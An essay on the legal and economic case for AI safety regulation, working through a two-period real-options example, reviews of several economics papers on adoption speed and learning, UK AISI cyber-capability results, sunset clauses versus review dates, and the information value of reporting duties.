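Suppose Congress lets an agency require "appropriate" safety tests for AI systems. The agency issues the example rule, which costs $2 billion a year and has a benefit that the agency describes only in words. After *Loper Bright*, a statute that mentions testing before release would protect the rule most clearly. If the agency instead relied on a general law about product safety or national defence, a court might decide that Congress never gave it this power.

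Even with clear authority, the agency would have to discuss the cost under *Michigan*. It wouldn't have to put a dollar value on the accident, but saying that "catastrophic risks may be substantial" would probably not be enough. It would need to explain how the accident could happen, which tests have revealed similar flaws, and why it believes testing would lower the yearly risk by at least 0.2 percentage points. A court is more likely to defer to that explanation than to a general statement about risk.

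The agency would also struggle to claim that nobody can quantify the risk, because expert panels have published estimates. A company challenging the rule could submit the lowest of them during the public comment period, and after the buyback case the agency would be unwise to ignore it. The agency would be safer reporting the whole range and explaining why it is too uncertain for a single benefit figure. Supporters of the rule can help by submitting research. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on federal AI proposals and requests for information, and found that businesses cited less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups in comments of the same length.

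Judges check whether an agency has explained its decision, not whether the decision is right, so a well-argued rule could survive even if testing removed no risk. A repeal could also survive if a later administration counted the $2 billion as a saving, described the lost protection in a paragraph and explained why it thought the danger was small.

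## Waiting, learning and revisable rules

The government risks less by adopting the example rule now if a later administration can repeal it. It can also wait until it knows more. A real option is the ability to delay, expand, revise or drop a decision after learning more, and that ability has value. The idea comes from finance, where an option is the right to buy something at an agreed price. A mining company has a similar right over land it hasn't dug up, because it can see whether the price of copper rises before it builds a mine.

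Waiting is worth something to the company because it can't recover its money once it has built the mine. If it could reverse the decision for free, it might as well start at once and stop if the price fell. The same reasoning favors waiting to adopt a safety rule, because the rule may be hard to repeal, firms can't recover what they spend on compliance, and a start-up that closes because of the rule may never reopen. But nobody can undo a disaster either, and a developer who publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't recall the copies, so there are also reasons to act before the evidence is complete.

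### A two-period example

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the danger is real, which here means that the yearly risk of the trillion-dollar accident is 2% and testing halves it. The example rule then prevents $10 billion of expected loss a year. If the danger isn't real, the rule prevents nothing. It costs $2 billion a year either way, and everyone learns the truth after one year. Ignoring discounting, the expected net benefits are:

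| | One later year | Two later years | Ten later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule | $4 billion | $6 billion | $22 billion |
| Wait, then adopt only if the danger is real | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $32 billion |
| Adopt now, then repeal if the danger isn't real | $5.2 billion | $8.4 billion | $34 billion |

A permanent rule gains 40% of $10 billion and costs $2 billion, so it is worth $2 billion every year. A government that waits gives up the first year's $2 billion, but afterwards it pays for the rule only if the rule is useful. Each later year is worth 40% of $8 billion, or $3.2 billion. Waiting therefore beats a permanent rule if at least two later years count. A rule that the government can repeal beats waiting by $2 billion however many years follow, because the two differ only in the first year.

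That lead depends on the chance of danger and on how much of the cost firms could recover. If the chance of danger were 10%, the rule would lose $1 billion on average in its first year, and waiting would be better than even a perfectly revisable rule by that amount. If firms first had to build test laboratories that have no other use, waiting would avoid that expense in the 60% of cases where the danger isn't real. Waiting would then be the better choice if the laboratories cost more than about $3.3 billion.

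Waiting loses $2 billion a year if nobody learns anything in the meantime. The accident record would help little, since a year without accidents would lower the estimate only from 40% to 39.5%. A government that wants an answer within a year has to get it from experiments, near misses or developers' own reports.

### The case for not passing AI bills

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a real option as long as they keep their authority in reserve. The total value of a new rule then includes both its immediate net benefit and its effect on their future flexibility. Rinehart thinks a widening gap between technology and slower-changing law, a common worry known as the pacing problem, is often a reason to wait and see where problems arise.

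He adds that waiting doesn't leave AI ungoverned, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already apply to it, as do consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases. This argument works well for harms like discrimination in hiring, where a court can compensate the victim. It is weaker for the example accident, because lawsuits and recalls usually come after the harm.

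Critics say the danger is too great to wait. Rinehart replies that hurried state laws are a poor way to handle speculative risks, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But the need for detection is a reason to require tests and reports, and detection helps only if someone can act on the results in time.

Rinehart's essay includes the value of being able to act later but not the value of being able to repeal a rule. In the example with ten later years, waiting is better than adopting the rule now only if the chance of failing to repeal a useless rule is above one in six. That assumes a government that waits is certain to act once the danger is proved. Rinehart doesn't estimate the chance that a useless rule would be repealed or the chance that a government that waits would act.

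Developers may also keep working while the regulator waits. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that standard real options theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan models this as a race in which each side fears that the other will move first. A government that postpones a rule in these conditions will later face more capable systems.

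### Learning in the laboratory

Economists have studied the closely related question of how quickly society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their illustration, they assume a 20% chance that the new technology has very harmful uses. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. The harm in each industry is then one to five times its output, and half of the industries that have switched can't switch back.

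Each year without a disaster makes danger less likely. If μ(t) is the chance of danger after t quiet years, then:

μ(t) / (1 − μ(t)) = 0.25 × e^(−t/20)

The chance falls from 20% to 19.2% after one year, 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, adoption takes about 40 years to reach every industry. If it grows by 3.8%, adoption takes almost 60 years.

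A better technology can justify slower adoption because the harm grows with the technology's abilities. At Acemoglu and Lensman's discount rate of 4%, harm that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year forever has a present value of about $71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is $500. The benefits grow too, but a delay of a few years removes only a small part of them. The 60-year figure depends on harm that continues forever and on a growth rate just below the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies faster adoption when the harm is small compared with an industry's output.

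In this model, unregulated firms adopt too early because they count only the harm they would bear themselves. A separate tax for each industry could correct this. If the government can't set so many taxes, it can keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough. Acemoglu and Lensman also point out that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. In the example rule, if testing removes a large share of the risk (a high e), that would be a reason to test and release AI systems instead of holding them back.

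### Learning from use

The case for delay in this model depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning from real use. In Gans's model, AI brings a benefit b in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage d, larger than b. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely the regulator is to discover any harm.

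Let q be the chance that AI is harmful and δ the weight on the second period. If the regulator allows full use at once and can withdraw AI when harm appears, the expected payoff is:

b − qd + δ(1 − q)b

Suppose the benefit is $1, the damage is $3, the chance of harm is 40% and the second period has a weight of 0.9. Full use then loses 20 cents on average in the first period but gains 54 cents in the second, so it is worthwhile because of what the regulator learns. It stops being worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 49%. The draft prints a minus sign where these payoffs imply a plus, which would put the limit at 90%.

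The answer changes if nobody can reverse the adoption. With the same numbers, the best level of use in the first period is:

| Chance that AI is harmful | The regulator learns nothing | Learns from use, can reverse it | Learns from use, can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When use is irreversible, learning makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and a slightly pessimistic one bolder. Gans thinks laboratories can predict harm well for things like drugs and building materials, but less well when harm depends on how people respond. For example, a school can learn whether AI tutors make up for the damage AI does to homework only by letting pupils use them.

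Gans mostly considers familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which tend to appear early enough for a regulator to react. The argument applies to the example accident only if smaller failures give warning of it. If the first sign of danger is the accident itself, which kills 50,000 people, learning from use costs $1 trillion.

A limited release is a middle option. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either allow a new system outright or require a trial on a small group of users before deciding whether to release it widely or withdraw it. They find this better than a tax on expected harm, because developers may be more optimistic than the public and the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary example of such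 a trial.

The trial's necessary size depends on how quickly harm shows up as the number of users grows. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the chance of learning something is (users / κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α is below 1. A trial with 1% of that number has a 10% chance if α is 0.5 and a 63% chance if α is 0.1. A small trial might reveal that a system gives dangerous instructions, but it would probably miss a failure that occurs only when thousands of hospitals and power companies rely on the same system.

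### Building capacity before writing rules

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI but avoid strict rules for now. They think that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody can yet say what risks it would bring, and that governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design legal powers. They also think that rules are hard to change once adopted and that early ones often miss their target, as with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

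Governments would instead protect whistleblowers, evaluate models themselves, write rules that they can adjust and require developers to report on their models. In a later summary, Bullock (2026) concedes that libertarians may see this as giving the government new powers and trusting it not to invent reasons to use them. A reader of that summary identified a harder problem, deciding when to use the powers. Without an agreed sign of danger, a government could keep preparing until after an accident.

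Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on such preparations, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. In the two-period example, preparation has a large but finite value. If it lets the government adopt the rule two years sooner after the danger is proved, it is worth 40% of two years at $8 billion a year, or $6.4 billion.

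Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, would lean further towards early rules. They think officials should err on the side of caution because the harm could be near-existential, but should treat regulation as an investment that includes options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Officials would monitor the rule and the technology, and reopen decisions when the evidence changed. This approach corresponds to the last row of the two-period table, which has the highest value in every column.

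Governments may be unwilling to reopen their decisions, though. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) argues that agreement on a rule is often so hard to reach that institutions prefer stability, and rules persist even when new evidence suggests changing them. Recent AI policy is a partial exception, since the EU has postponed its high-risk duties and the proposed American reporting rule has lapsed. Neither change followed a discovery that the danger was smaller than expected, so even rules that are easy to revise may not be revised in response to evidence.

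### How fast evidence arrives

Cybersecurity is one area where governments are learning quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

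AISI's forecasts went out of date just as quickly. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models then substantially exceeded both trends.

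These results suggest that a regulator can learn a great deal within a year without waiting for an accident, though mostly about the models' abilities. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the December tests, and a regulator can't infer from a successful attack on a simulated network how often someone will attack a real hospital or how many people would die. The results are a reason to raise p, the yearly probability of the accident, but they don't determine by how much.

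A test that finds a dangerous ability is also more reliable than one that finds none. Once a model has broken into a network, we know AI can do it, but a failure may mean only that the testers stopped too early. AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more text processing than typical tests allow, and solved some tasks for the first time when they had it. A failure is also weak evidence about the next model, as GPT-5.6 Sol's was. The two-period example leaves out this change between models, because in it the truth stays the same once someone has learned it. If each year's systems had a separate 40% chance of being dangerous, knowing whether last year's were dangerous would be no help in judging this year's, and a government that waited to find out would lose $2 billion every year.

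There is also little time to act on a warning. In 2025, models that anyone can download trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on hacking, and AISI later found a smaller gap. If a country needs a year to pass a law, similar abilities might already have spread beyond the developers it meant to regulate.

Legislators can save time by passing a rule in advance that takes effect only when something specified happens, such as a model breaking into a network of a certain difficulty. In the two-period example, each year saved this way is worth $3.2 billion. But the trigger may be badly chosen. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on top of another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.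 They would let an agency update such definitions, though this would somewhat reduce democratic control.

### Sunset clauses and review dates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A review date obliges officials to reconsider the rule, which stays in force unless they change it. The two designs are equally good if the government always acts on the evidence, but they fail in different ways when it doesn't. Suppose the government acts on what it has learned only 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the law as it is for the next ten years:

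| | Always acts on the evidence | Acts 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | $22 billion | $22 billion |
| Wait, then adopt if needed | $32 billion | $22.4 billion |
| Rule with a sunset clause after one year | $34 billion | $24.4 billion |
| Rule with a review after one year | $34 billion | $30.4 billion |

The review does better than the sunset clause because forgetting to repeal a useless rule wastes $2 billion a year, while forgetting to renew a useful one loses $8 billion a year. The sunset clause would do better if the chance of danger were below 20%, the point at which the rule itself breaks even. Legislators should therefore set the default to whatever they would choose if they learned nothing new.

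Reviews are less help against the most severe harms, because a later review can't correct a mistake that has already killed everyone. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, recommends regular review and updating as the normal way to regulate new technologies. It treats extreme risks separately and suggests using scenarios to plan for them before they appear.

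### What a reporting duty is worth

A reporting duty prevents little harm directly, so its main benefit is information. Officials usually describe that benefit in words rather than numbers, as the US Commerce Department did for its proposed reporting rule. But they can estimate it by asking which decision the information might change.

Suppose the example rule has ten more years to run, and nobody will learn whether the danger is real unless developers report their test results. Learning the truth would let the government repeal the rule in the 60% of cases where it is useless, which would save an average of $1.2 billion a year, or $12 billion in total. Industry's highest estimate for the American proposal was about $12 million across 15 companies. If a year's reports cost that much, they would pay for themselves by raising the chance of learning the truth by 1 in 1,000. Winter and Bullock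 think the burden would be even smaller, with about five companies each sending one email every few months.

Real reports are less clear than that. Suppose they contain a warning 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. The government keeps the rule after a warning and repeals it otherwise. The rule then prevents the $10 billion loss in 32% of cases and costs $2 billion in 44%, for an average net benefit of $2.32 billion a year. Without the reports, the rule is worth $2 billion a year, so the reports add $320 million.

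If the two figures were 60% and 40%, the reports would be worth nothing. Even without a warning, the government would put the chance of danger at 31%, above the 20% needed to justify the rule, so it would keep the rule whatever the reports contained. Before imposing a reporting duty, an agency should therefore be able to name a result that would change its policy.

Developers also have to be honest in the reports they write. Winter and Bullock recommend independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks.

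### Which way the method errs

An analyst can reach almost any conclusion by choosing which mistake to call irreversible. One who assumes that rules are permanent and AI systems are easy to withdraw will recommend waiting too often, while one who assumes the opposite will recommend regulating too early. A fair analysis needs to estimate the probability that the government will repeal a useless rule, that it will adopt a needed one, that firms can recover from a mistaken rule, and that society can recover from a mistaken release.

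When harms are severe but unlikely, waiting too long is the more likely error. Years without harm seem reassuring but are weak evidence of safety, and people can see the cost of compliance but not the risk. A government can also always justify another delay by expecting better evidence next year. In the two-period example, each year that the uncertainty remains costs a waiting government another $2 billion, so five such years would eliminate the $10 billion advantage that waiting was expected to have over a permanent rule.

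The method can favour regulation too strongly when officials assume they will revise a rule later but never do. If the chance of danger is 10% and they adopt the example rule as an experiment, they expect to lose $1 billion in the first year and gain $800 million each year after that. Without the review, they expect to lose $1 billion every year.
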